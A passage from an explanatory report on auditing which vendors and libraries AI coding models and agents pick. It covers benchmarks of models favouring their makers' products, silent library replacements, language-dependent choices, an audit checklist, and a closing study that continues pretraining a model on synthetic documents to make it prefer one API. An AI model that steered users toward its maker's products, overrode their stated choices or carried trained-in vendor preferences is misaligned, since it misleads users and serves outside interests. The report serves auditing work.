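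This objection greatly weakens the library results. Flask meets every requirement in the web server prompt, and FastAPI's faster growth in stars does not make it the better choice. NumPy is free and many projects need it anyway, so importing it unnecessarily usually does little harm. The same objection applies to high Gini values, because the use of OpenWeather in 72% of weather programs would not be a problem if it suited most of them.

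The objection is less convincing when several well-known products compete. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 170 Python libraries and scored the quality of their code. Some gaps were large. In one example, GPT-4o's code scored 90 out of 100 with the geographic library GDAL and 49 with Shapely, a library of similar popularity. When the researchers repeated the prompts, however, the gap was no more than about 20%. Only 11% of competing pairs differed significantly, and the better library in a pair usually varied from model to model. A developer who defends a default by saying that its model writes better code with it should therefore have test results for that model and product.

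Popularity does not justify writing the trading platforms in Python either, since C++ was second only to Python in the popularity index that Gu and colleagues used. The prompt specifically asked for low latency, and most of the models recommended C++ for the job when the researchers asked them directly. This weakens the argument that Python is reasonable for a first prototype even if the final product needs something faster.

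The objection applies least to the silent replacements, because the user had already chosen. Even if Google's speech recognition is very good, a request to fix a bug gives the model no reason to switch to it without saying so. The exceptions are cases where the task justifies a change, such as when a Python library has no good Java equivalent. Editing tasks are especially useful to an auditor because the user's own choice is the baseline. Models can also override explicit instructions about languages. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that they often wrote code in a different language from the one the prompt had specified.

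Popularity among paying customers also doesn't easily explain Microsoft's low share. Microsoft's cloud business was larger than Google's when *The Invisible Hand* ran its tests, yet all seven models used Google's services more than twice as often as Microsoft's. Google's products may have been more common in public code, which would explain why the models used them more but wouldn't make them the right choice for the user.

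## Testing whether a model favors its maker's products

Google sells the Gemini models and many of the cloud services that generated code uses, so it may gain a customer when Gemini picks Google Cloud. Vertical integration bias (VIB), the sign of such favouritism, here means that Gemini uses Google's products more often than the control models do.

### How VIBENCH compares the models

Catal and colleagues built VIBENCH around 20 scenarios, from speech recognition to password storage. They used official documentation to confirm that several vendors offer a suitable service for each one. Every scenario contains four small tasks. For file storage, these are uploading a file, creating a temporary download link, reading a file's metadata and listing the stored files.

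Each task comes in three forms: a plain instruction, a piece of Python code with gaps to fill, and an instruction followed by a list of suitable products. The list is in random order, and the model may use a product that is not on it. Each of the 13 models answered each of the 240 prompts five times, for 1,200 answers per model and 15,600 in total. Ten of the models have ties to a tested vendor, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, and the other three are controls.

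Catal and colleagues then ran ten of the 13 models as coding agents in OpenCode, an open-source program that works with models from any company. In each run the agent wrote a repository of ten Python files. Four files did the same jobs as the single-request tasks, two held shared helper code, and four did later jobs such as translation. The researchers dropped the gap-filling prompts, which don't suit whole repositories. That left 200 runs per model, or 2,000 in total.

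The table shows how often each model used products from its maker or its maker's partner, and the difference from the controls in percentage points. The agent figures cover only the four files that match the single-request tasks.

| Model | Tied vendor | Share of single answers | VIB | Share in agent runs | VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | +18.8 | 71.4% | +39.2 |
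| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | −4.5 | 48.5% | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | +12.2 | 53.1% | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | −13.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | 35.1% | +7.9 | 38.1% | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | 27.7% | +0.5 | 26.8% | +6.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | 3.2% | +2.9 | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | 2.8% | +2.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
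| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | 3.3% | +3.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.2% | 0.0 | 4.4% | +3.3 |

### Single answers

In single answers, six of the ten models affiliated with a vendor favoured that vendor's products by a statistically significant margin. Two leaned significantly the other way, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no clear difference from the controls.

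Models from the same company could differ sharply. Amazon's Nova Pro used Amazon services more than the controls did, but Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of answers and Amazon's in only 11.8%. Auditors therefore need to test each model separately, including the cheaper versions.

The IBM results are statistically significant but small. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM in 3.2% of its answers, while the controls averaged 0.2%. The ratio is large, but the difference is only about three answers in every 100. The same model used Google in 41.7% of its answers.

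Some models' scores depended heavily on the form of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +30.9 with plain instructions and +28.9 with gaps to fill, but −3.5 when the prompt listed the alternatives. Granite 4.0 H Small showed the opposite pattern, scoring +7.3 with the list and no more than +1.0 without it. Granite may rarely suggest an IBM product unless the prompt names it. An auditor would have missed IBM's tilt by using only plain instructions, and Google's by using only lists.

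### Agent runs

All seven affiliated models that ran as agents had statistically significant positive scores. Every score except Granite's was significantly higher than in single answers, and Catal and colleagues conclude from this that agent workflows amplify the bias.

For the Google and Amazon models, the raw shares support this conclusion. Both Gemini models increased their use of Google products by more than 24 points, and Nova Pro increased its use of Amazon products by 15. GPT-5.4's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.8%, but its VIB rose by more than six points because the controls' average fell much further, from 27.2% to 19.9%. The controls' decline also accounts for about seven of the ten points that GPT-5.4 Mini gained. Auditors should check the raw shares before describing a higher VIB score as a stronger preference.

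The increase from single answers to agent runs also depended on the prompt, and the prompt's effect differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from +30.9 to +39.3 with plain instructions and from −3.5 to +39.1 with a list of products. Nova Pro rose from +4.9 to +51.0 with plain instructions but fell from +16.8 to +10.6 with a list.

To check whether OpenCode had caused the results, the researchers repeated the agent test with OpenAI's Agents SDK. They collected 1,818 finished repositories, as DeepSeek V3.2 did not complete all its runs. The five Google, Amazon and OpenAI models stayed positive, with scores from +8.1 to +37.2. The small effects disappeared, with Granite falling to +0.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to −0.9. Nova Pro's score with plain instructions fell from +51.0 to +26.2, so even a large score depends partly on the program that runs the agent.

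### Changing the list of products

Catal and colleagues also varied the order of the product list for four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, Nova Pro and Granite 4.0 H Small. In agent runs, these models used their own side's product in 67.3% of the matching files when it came first in the list and 30.2% when it came last. This 37-point difference is larger than every agent VIB score except Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The main test shuffled the list, so its order did not cause the main results, but an audit with a fixed order could easily produce a false finding of bias.

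In single answers, an option's position hardly changed the average across models, but it shifted individual models' choices in opposite directions. Granite used IBM in 21.9% of answers when IBM came first and 2.1% when it came last. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro preferred later options. Nova Pro's use of Amazon rose from 23.5% when Amazon came first to 46.7% when it came last.

Removing the product from the list had a much larger effect. The four models then used their own side's products in 0.7% of cases, down from 26.3% in single answers and 34.9% in agent runs, even though the prompt allowed unlisted products. An auditor who leaves the maker's product off the list will therefore find almost no preference for it, even in a model that often picks it when there is no list.

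### Whether the first choice spreads to later files

The four later files in each repository test whether an early choice carries over into unrelated work. In the messaging scenario, the first file publishes an event, and the later files summarise results, check messages for unsafe content, translate them and store records. A program can publish through Google and translate through Amazon, so the first choice doesn't determine the others.

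Catal and colleagues took the runs in which the first file used the model's affiliated vendor and calculated that vendor's share of the later files. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share, at 90.3%, based on the 149 runs in which its first file used Google, out of 197 where the vendor was identifiable. The share was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro, 58.8% for GPT-5.4 and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 77.8%, but from only nine runs, with a confidence interval from 44.4% to 100%.

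These figures do not prove that the first choice caused the later ones. A model that uses Google for almost everything would use it in the later files even if its first file had used Amazon. Many of the later jobs, such as summarising text, also call for an AI service, which companies like Google sell. A fairer comparison would include runs of the same model that began with a different vendor. Better still, an auditor could write the first file by hand, using Google in half the runs and Amazon in the other half, and let the agent write the rest.

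Staying with one vendor can also make sense, since the user then has one account, one bill and one set of keys. It increases lock-in whatever the reason, but it is vendor bias only to the extent that convenience doesn't explain it.

### Weak points in the comparison

Because the three controls differ so much, a stricter test compares each affiliated model with whichever control used its vendor most. In agent runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash still leads by 29.6 points, Nova Pro by 24.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini by 12.9, so those three leads hold whichever control is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead shrinks to 6.7 points and GPT-5.4's to 1.6. The published confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of controls, because the resampling varies the prompts but keeps the same three controls.

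The controls may also favour their own makers. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all sell access to their models, and a few VIBENCH scenarios call for a hosted model. If Mistral's model picks Mistral in those scenarios, the controls use the five tested vendors less, which raises those vendors' VIB. An auditor can check for this by leaving those scenarios out.

The scores for OpenAI's models are hard to interpret because VIBENCH treats Microsoft and OpenAI as one vendor. In most scenarios, the listed option is a Microsoft product such as Azure Blob Storage. OpenAI's products appear only in the scenarios about hosted models and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). GPT-5.4 Mini's +18.2 could therefore reflect a preference for OpenAI, for Microsoft or for both. Counting the two companies separately would show which, and the counts would remain useful if the partnership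 changed again.

Catal and colleagues acknowledge that the services differ in popularity, maturity and exact behaviour. The controls correct for these differences only if every model responds to them the same way. A Google model may, for example, write more reliable code for Google's services than for Amazon's, which would make part of its preference sensible. VIBENCH records which vendor the code uses, not how well the code works. Catal and colleagues therefore say that their results are not "evidence of intent, causal self-preferencing, or an internal model mechanism".

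The benchmark has no VIB score for Claude because none of the 13 models comes from Anthropic. The researchers did use Claude Opus 4.6 to help refine their labelling rules.

### Codex, Claude Code and Statsig

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a comparison by Amplifying, does include Claude. Ong gave the same 60 open-ended requests to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3. The requests covered 12 product categories, with five wordings for each. The agents worked in up to five small repositories, three times in each, and Ong reset the repository after every request. This produced 1,470 responses, half from each agent. Ong reviewed them by hand and recorded the main recommendation in each, or "Custom/DIY" if the agent wrote the feature itself.

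The agents had the same most common answer in seven of the 12 categories, and in six of those it was to build the feature themselves. Ong had included two categories because OpenAI and Anthropic had each bought a company that competes there. One was feature flags, which let a team turn a feature on for only some of its users. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 20 of 75 responses (27%). Claude Code never recommended Statsig, though it mentioned the product in 21 responses.

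The 75 responses come from only 25 combinations of wording and repository, each run three times. Even if the repeats had always agreed, the result would be about seven picks out of 25 against none, which is unlikely to be chance.

OpenAI owned Statsig only briefly. It announced the purchase on 2 September 2025, subject to regulatory approval (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). The deal had closed by March 2026, when Ong ran the test. That May, the analytics company Amplitude said on an earnings call that it was taking over Statsig's brand, customers and technology under an agreement signed the previous Friday (Amplitude, 2026). OpenAI kept the Statsig team and went on using the technology internally. An auditor who looked up Statsig's owner today could miss its tie to OpenAI at the time of the test.

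Ownership could explain the gap, since OpenAI had an interest in Statsig's sales and announced that Statsig's founder would lead product engineering for Codex. OpenAI was also a Statsig customer before the purchase, so its own code may have contained many examples of the product. It is not publicly known whether any of that code was in Codex's training data.

The agents also differed widely on products that neither company had bought, however, and this weakens the case for ownership:

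| Product | Used for | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | Feature flags | 27% | 0% |
| Cloudflare Workers | Running code close to users | 49% | 9% |
| Cloudflare Images | Image processing | 22% | 0% |
| OneSignal | Text messages and notifications | 21% | 0% |
| Typesense | Search | 19% | 0% |
| Twilio | Text messages and notifications | 25% | 59% |

A gap as large as Statsig's is fairly ordinary for these two agents, but it should stand out if ownership is the main cause.

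Both agents worked in the same repositories, so the repositories are a poor explanation for the gap. They do influence the picks, though. For scheduled jobs in a project built with the Next.js web framework, Codex chose Vercel Cron 80% of the time and Claude Code 93%, but each chose it in less than a quarter of its responses across all repositories.

Web search may also have contributed. When a user asked for the best platform for A/B testing and feature flags, Codex recommended Statsig and cited Statsig's documentation, its pricing page and Vercel's announcement that Statsig had joined the Vercel marketplace. Claude Code recommended PostHog without citing any sources. Armature found that Codex searches far more often than Claude Code, so Codex's picks may depend partly on which pages its searches return. An auditor could test this by repeating the requests with search turned off for both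 agents.

The comparison also lacks a control. With only two agents, the gap could mean that Codex recommends Statsig too often or that Claude Code recommends it too rarely, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which owned Statsig at the time. Running the same requests with several unaffiliated models would show which agent is unusual. Testing OpenAI models from before the company bought Statsig in September 2025 would also help, because if they already favored Statsig, the purchase did not create the preference.

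### Claude Code and Bun

The other category Ong chose for its ownership tie was JavaScript runtimes, the programs that run JavaScript code outside a browser. Anthropic had bought one of them, Bun. Claude Code and Codex both usually mentioned Bun, but Claude Code made it the main recommendation in 19 of 30 responses (63%) and Codex did so in four (13%).

This gap is larger than Statsig's, but the evidence is weaker. The 30 responses come from ten combinations of wording and repository. If repeats of the same combination had always agreed, the result would be about six picks against one, which chance could produce. Some answers also weren't about runtimes. According to Amplifying's slides for the study, 17% of Claude Code's main recommendations in this category were for Vitest, a testing tool.

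Anthropic's tie to Bun also began before the purchase. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic acquires Bun*, dates the announcement to 2 December 2025 and says that Claude Code had adopted Bun in July. Anthropic described the two companies as close partners "for many months" before the deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR* adds that Claude Code ships as a Bun program. Working with Bun every day could have shaped the model's training tasks or persuaded Anthropic's engineers that Bun is good. Because Bun is free and open source, recommending it doesn't bring Anthropic a paying customer the way recommending Google Cloud can for Google.

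One published answer gives a better reason for concern. A user with a Next.js project asked which JavaScript runtime to use and whether there was something faster. Claude Code recommended Bun, saying it would speed up installation and development, but added that the server would still run on Node.js, which the project already used. Codex advised keeping Node.js and suggested Bun only for faster package installation or as an experiment, because Vercel's support for running Next.js on Bun was still in beta. An auditor could run the same request on Claude models from before July 2025 and on several unaffiliated models, and check each time whether the recommended runtime would run the server.

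## Testing whole agents in real code repositories

Tests of whole agents measure the combined effect of the model, the existing code, any web searches and the agent's freedom to write a feature itself instead of adopting a product. They show what users get more accurately than tests of single requests do, but their results are harder to explain.

### How much the existing code matters

*Precedent or Intent?* gave four agents a choice between two equally correct ways of writing something, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no relevant code in the repository, the agents used their shared default in 359 of 360 sessions. When all the existing code did it the other way, they followed that code, again in 359 of 360 sessions. With three examples of the other way, agents switched 96% of the time if the examples handled the same kind of data as the new feature, but only 4% of the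 time if they handled a related kind.

The experiment tested coding patterns, whereas adopting a vendor may also require a new package and an account. Even so, an auditor who removes a vendor from a repository should check nearby files for leftover code, because even one helper function could determine the result.

Agents also use a wide range of libraries in real projects. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 different external libraries in agents' pull requests and contrasted this with the few libraries favoured in single-request tests. Much of the variety probably comes from the projects, since 1,832 repositories need more kinds of library than a set of test questions does. The variety is therefore only weak evidence that agents lack strong defaults when a project leaves the choice open.

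### What Claude Code chose in February 2026

Ong and Vikati wrote 100 open-ended prompts, such as "add user authentication", with five wordings for each of 20 product categories. They ran Claude Code in four new projects: a Next.js web app, a Python API, a React app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. Three Claude models each answered every suitable combination of prompt and project three times. This produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had an identifiable main pick.

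GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other jobs when code changes, received 152 of the 162 picks in its category (94%). The payment processor Stripe received 64 of 70 (91%). These shares exclude responses without a clear pick, and Stripe's share falls to 71% when all 90 payment responses are counted. In over half of the 357 responses without a pick, Claude Code had asked a question or requested permission, which may be what a user wants. An auditor should therefore report such responses separately.

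A high share can have causes other than bias. GitHub Actions is an obvious choice for a project on GitHub, and Claude Code gave that reason in one published answer. Stripe's share is harder to explain by the project itself, since Claude Code often listed competitors such as Paddle and PayPal as alternatives.

Claude Code wrote the feature itself in 252 cases (12% of all picks), more often than it picked any single product. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories but was the most common answer in only three: feature flags, authentication and, narrowly, real-time updates. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of the 252 cases and judged about 80% to be genuine.

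Whether Claude Code wrote its own code or used an existing tool often depended on the project. It always wrote its own login code in the Python project, but in the Next.js project 91% of its picks for login were the library NextAuth.js. For hosting, it always recommended Vercel for the two web apps and usually recommended Railway for the Python API. Ong and Vikati found that none of the 112 hosting responses made Amazon, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure the main pick.

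Models also differed in which library they chose to connect the Next.js app to a database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the newer Drizzle. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data explains such shifts. A later training cutoff can't be the reason here, because Amplifying's later study lists the same cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. The difference could still come from the mix of training text or the later stages of training.

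### Newer Claude models build more themselves

In July 2026, Amplifying published a repeat of the test with Claude Fable 5, which gave 810 responses and 761 picks. Custom code made up 21.4% of the picks, compared with 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and between 11% and 13.7% for the three models in the February study.

| Category | Most common pick, February | Most common pick, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and deployment | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
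| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |
| Authentication | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Forms and validation | React Hook Form, 52% | Custom code, 48% |

Caching (keeping copies of data for quick reuse) changed the most. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and usually chose the data store Redis. Fable wrote its own in 16 of 28 picks, on the grounds that a small program running as a single process needs nothing more. That argument is reasonable, so writing its own code more often is not in itself a worse default.

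Amplifying attributes the increase to the model generation. On the 248 prompts that both newer models answered, Fable and Opus 4.8 made the same choice between building and adopting 95% of the time, and picked the same tool 80% of the time. But both are Anthropic models, and Claude Code may have changed between the February and June runs. The labelling may also have changed. Amplifying says it extracted the picks in this comparison by hand, but the older models' shares match the 252 custom builds that Claude labelled in February. A change in labelling could explain part of the increase, but hardly the change in caching.

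The leading pick changed in six of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared. One of these changes is partly an effect of pooling projects in different languages. Among database libraries, the overall lead passed from SQLModel to Drizzle, but SQLModel is for Python and Drizzle is for JavaScript, so they don't compete. Drizzle already led in the Next.js project in February, while in Python the lead changed from SQLModel to SQLAlchemy.

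Fable's most frequent choice varied by project in 13 of the 20 categories. Some differences were unavoidable because a Python testing tool can't test JavaScript. File storage is more informative because any of the services could have worked in any of the web projects. Fable most often chose Cloudflare R2 for Next.js, Amazon S3 for Python and Supabase Storage for the React app. An auditor who tested only one of these projects would have reported a strong preference for the vendor Fable chose most often there.

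Custom code can also postpone a vendor choice. In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a product that could replace the code later, and it named Redis for all 16 of its caches. In one login task, it wrote the code itself because Supabase required an account and keys that only the user could create. An auditor could supply working test accounts in half the runs to see how often this obstacle changes the agent's choice.

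### The same questions in English and Chinese

*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared Claude Code with two Chinese agents, Moonshot's Kimi Code and Z.ai's ZCode. Each agent answered 60 questions in English and the same 60 in Chinese, in up to five projects and two full runs. The questions covered 12 categories, each with at least one serious Chinese competitor. The prompts named no vendor, and all the traffic came from US addresses.

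The language of the question strongly affected which vendors the agents picked. In English, vendors that mainly serve mainland China received under 2% of each agent's picks. In Chinese, they received 19.8% of Claude Code's picks, 25.8% of Kimi Code's and 30.5% of ZCode's. The agents often kept the Western product and added a second recommendation for users in China.

There are good reasons for some of this. The agents noted that Google's push notification service does not reach Android phones in China, and that people there pay with Alipay. For text messages and notifications, where Western services work worst, Chinese vendors received 54% to 56% of each agent's picks in Chinese. They received none of the picks for search. The database TiDB, from a Chinese-founded company with customers worldwide, was chosen in all 48 responses to the two questions that suited it, in both languages.

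Some of the difference between languages was ordinary variation between runs. Claude Code's top pick differed between an English question and its translation in 30.4% of pairs, but it also differed between two runs of the same question 20.7% of the time. The language effect is therefore closer to 10 points than to 30. ZCode's top pick changed in 60.9% of translated pairs and 34.9% of the time between runs, so the language effect was clearly larger for ZCode.

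The model's country of origin made little difference in English. Kimi Code and Claude Code gave the same top pick 62.7% of the time, almost the same as the 62.1% agreement between the two Chinese agents. Origin mattered more in Chinese, especially when the question was which language model to build on:

| Agent | Named its own maker, in English | Named its own maker, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 5) | 100% | 100% |
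| Kimi Code (Kimi K3) | 0% | 56.7% |
| ZCode (GLM-5.2) | 0% | 48.3% |

Testing only in English would have found no self-preference in either Chinese agent. But their answers in Chinese are not clear evidence of favouritism, because both agents named DeepSeek, a competitor, more often than their own maker, and Kimi Code gave network access and payment inside China as reasons for its advice. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers, which is harder to explain by users' needs. Each agent ran in its maker's own program with a hidden system prompt, so the preference could come from the program, the model or both.

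### Three agents that implement their choice

Armature ran 16,893 sessions in which Claude Code, Codex or Cursor installed what it chose. The firm used coding agents to write 75 repositories in 10 languages, modelled on statistics from public GitHub projects. It then removed existing services from some versions of the repositories so that the agents being tested had a choice to make.

The 1,163 prompts represented four kinds of user. A hobbyist described only a symptom, a junior engineer usually named the type of product, a senior engineer gave requirements, and an engineer at a large company added rules on compliance and purchasing. Between a fifth and a quarter of the prompts also mentioned cost, expected usage or a similar factor. Gemini 3.7 Flash simulated the user and approved the agent's first choice. A second instance of the same model reviewed the conversation and the code changes,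 discarded invalid sessions and identified the product the agent had chosen.

Claude Code relied on memory far more often than Codex, but when it searched the web, it opened three times as many pages. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same product in only 42% of the situations that Armature compared. For voice agents, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's own Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Codex's choice could be a sign of self-preference, but it comes from a single category with no unaffiliated control.

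Searching can change an agent's choice for reasons unrelated to training. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that agents regularly chose Postmark over the email service Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day. A vendor could therefore gain or lose picks by editing its pricing page. An auditor who doesn't save the pages an agent read could mistake the resulting shift in picks for a change in the model.

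Here too, the product agents chose most often varied with the programming language. Pinggy reports that Resend led for email in TypeScript projects, SendGrid in Python and Azure Communication Services in Java. Claude Code built the feature itself in 19% of sessions, compared with about 10% for Codex and Cursor. Agents did not always choose products they knew, as they mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions but never chose it.

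### Which results to trust

Stripe led in all four studies. It received 91% of payment picks in the February study, all of them in the Fable study, and about nine in ten in Armature's sessions. In the fourth, Claude Code, Kimi Code and ZCode each named it in every English answer about payments. The February, Fable and Armature studies also all found that Vercel led in Next.js projects, that Claude Code often built features itself, and that the project's language and framework strongly influenced the picks. These shared results are unlikely to come from one firm's prompts or labels.

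The results for databases conflict. Armature found that Neon, which sells hosted PostgreSQL, won 66% of database picks, while Amplifying's *Neon* reports that it got none of the 125 picks in the February study. An agent that sets up PostgreSQL on Neon has chosen both, and Amplifying counted that choice as PostgreSQL. Armature's judge rejected answers that named a monitoring standard without a platform to run it on, and it may have treated PostgreSQL without a host the same way. The question asked also affects the result. When Ong and Vikati asked in English about managed databases, Claude Code named Neon in 45% of its answers.

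Both firms have vendors as customers, and Armature describes its study as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. The firms most clearly benefit if readers conclude that agents' choices matter and can change. A result that favoured a client would be a more serious conflict of interest, so an auditor should ask who the clients are.

Labelling is another weak point. In February, Claude labelled Claude Code's answers, and a check of 50 labels found about 85% correct. The stated confidence intervals don't account for these errors. The labels also record what the response recommended, which may differ from what the agent installed. Armature's judge did examine the code, but it comes from Google, which sells some of the competing products. Armature published fewer than a third of its sessions (5,292), so the rules for discarding sessions could affect the result as much as the agents' preferences.

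The firms also chose the categories by hand, which affects every overall percentage. Feature flags and authentication accounted for 107 of the 252 custom builds in February. Without those two categories, the share of custom code would fall from 12% to about 8%. Results for one category in one type of project are safer to quote than overall averages.

### A checklist for running such a test

- Start every run clean. Reset the repository, open a new session and use an empty home directory. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, a test of 23 models in empty folders, found that without a clean home directory Claude Code loaded his own email and calendar connections. Check for instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` as well. In *Precedent or Intent?*, a rule in such a file raised the use of the requested pattern, in code that worked, from none of 120 runs to 117.

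- Use several stacks and report each one separately. Include at least two in which all the competing products would work, and remove any code that already settles the choice.

- Leave product names out of the prompts, and have someone else look for hints. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a plan for an experiment, require reviewers to find no problem in two consecutive rounds. If users write in several languages, test those too.

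- Repeat each prompt, and compare an agent with itself before comparing it with others. Lulla and Zhang plan one run per condition, but will use three if fewer than 80% of the conditions in a trial give the same build-or-adopt decision five times out of five. Exact products vary more. In the February study, only 73% of prompts led to the same tool in all three runs.

- Decide in advance what counts as a pick. Record the technology, the host and any custom code separately, and keep the responses that contain no pick. Have two people label a sample without seeing each other's answers. When Ong and Vikati did this for the Chinese study, the coders agreed on 59 of 60 main picks. Automatic rules can do much worse. In its Codex comparison, Amplifying estimated from a spot check that its rules were about 90% accurate, but a full review corrected 224 of 1,470 labels, or 15%.

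- Record the packages the agent installs and uses as well as its advice, which can differ from its code. Lulla and Zhang plan to measure how many new libraries the agent tells the user about:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\text{disclosed}\cap\text{used}|}{|\text{used}|}$$

Here "used" is the set of new external libraries in the code, and "disclosed" is the set the agent names in its reply. If the code uses three new libraries and the reply names two of them, coverage is 2/3. An agent can call a managed service over the network without installing its library, so checking for managed services also requires searching the code for endpoints and key names.

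- Run the finished program. Schipper installed and started each project the way a user would, and several apparent failures turned out to be faults in the test. A product that the agent chose but could not get working should count separately from one that works.

- Save the exact versions, the web pages the agent read and the name of the model that answered. Schipper took that name from the agent's own records, because the name in a menu may not match the model that did the work.

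## Checking whether training text or the prompt explains the preference

A vendor that appears often in public code has an advantage with coding agents even if nobody tries to favour it. An auditor who finds a strong default should therefore work out how much of it could come from the training text and how much depends on the wording of the prompt.

### How a frequent name becomes a default

Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the piece of text that came next. On average, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose 60% of the Python files that store something in the cloud import Amazon's SDK and 40% import Google's. A well-trained model completing such a file will give the two SDKs probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

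Its actual choices can be more lopsided. A program that samples from the model first adjusts the probabilities according to the temperature:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $q_i$ is the adjusted probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which makes the split 69/31. At 0.25 the split is 84/16, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%.

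With several options, a modest lead can become a strong default. At a temperature of 0.25, a language with 30% of the training text would be chosen 74% of the time if the others had 20%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 10%. Twist and colleagues found that their models used Python for roughly 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks. Python became the leading language on GitHub only recently, so they would expect an even sample of GitHub to produce a more balanced mix. They suspect that developers favoured Python when they assembled the training data or in later training. They may be right, but sharpening alone could turn a fairly small lead into a very large one.

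The temperature setting accounts for only part of the sharpening. Blankenstein and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's bias by averaging its bias toward particular APIs and its bias toward particular list positions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 lowered the score only from about 0.350 to 0.285, so most of the preference was in the model's own probabilities.

Frequency in training text also differs from current popularity, because older products have had more time to accumulate code and tutorials. Twist and colleagues found that models used the data library pandas, from 2010, in 58% of benchmark tasks and never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 whose GitHub stars were growing twice as fast.

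### Raters who prefer the familiar answer

Developers often train models further on human judgements of which answers are better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training pushes models toward typical answers, even when less typical ones are just as good, because people tend to prefer familiar text.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers then measured how probable each answer was according to two models that had only been pretrained. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable answers. The estimated strength of this preference, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, where 0 would mean no preference.

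*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what a model would learn from such ratings if the training worked perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request and $y$ an answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability before this stage of training, and $\pi^*$ is its probability afterwards. $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If two answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for both, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative odds, just as a temperature of $1/\gamma$ would. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, $\gamma$ would be 2, and a 60/40 preference would become 69/31 before any sampling. Sampling at a temperature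 of 0.5 would then sharpen it to 84/16.

When vendors are interchangeable, answers tie on quality, so the argument should apply. However, the HelpSteer test did not cover vendor choices, and equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If typical answers are also clearer, $\alpha$ partly measures a reasonable preference for clarity.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traced a loss of variety to preference training and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety. An auditor therefore has reason to ask for the preference data as well as the pretraining text, and to check how often each vendor appears in the answers raters preferred.

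### Training a model to prefer one API

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the effect of exposure directly. They chose Text Language by API-Ninjas, an API that detects which language a text is in, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write documents about it in styles such as blog notes, release notes and troubleshooting checklists. Each document was about 1,200 words long and repeatedly mentioned the API's name and description. They then continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens of these documents (tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words).

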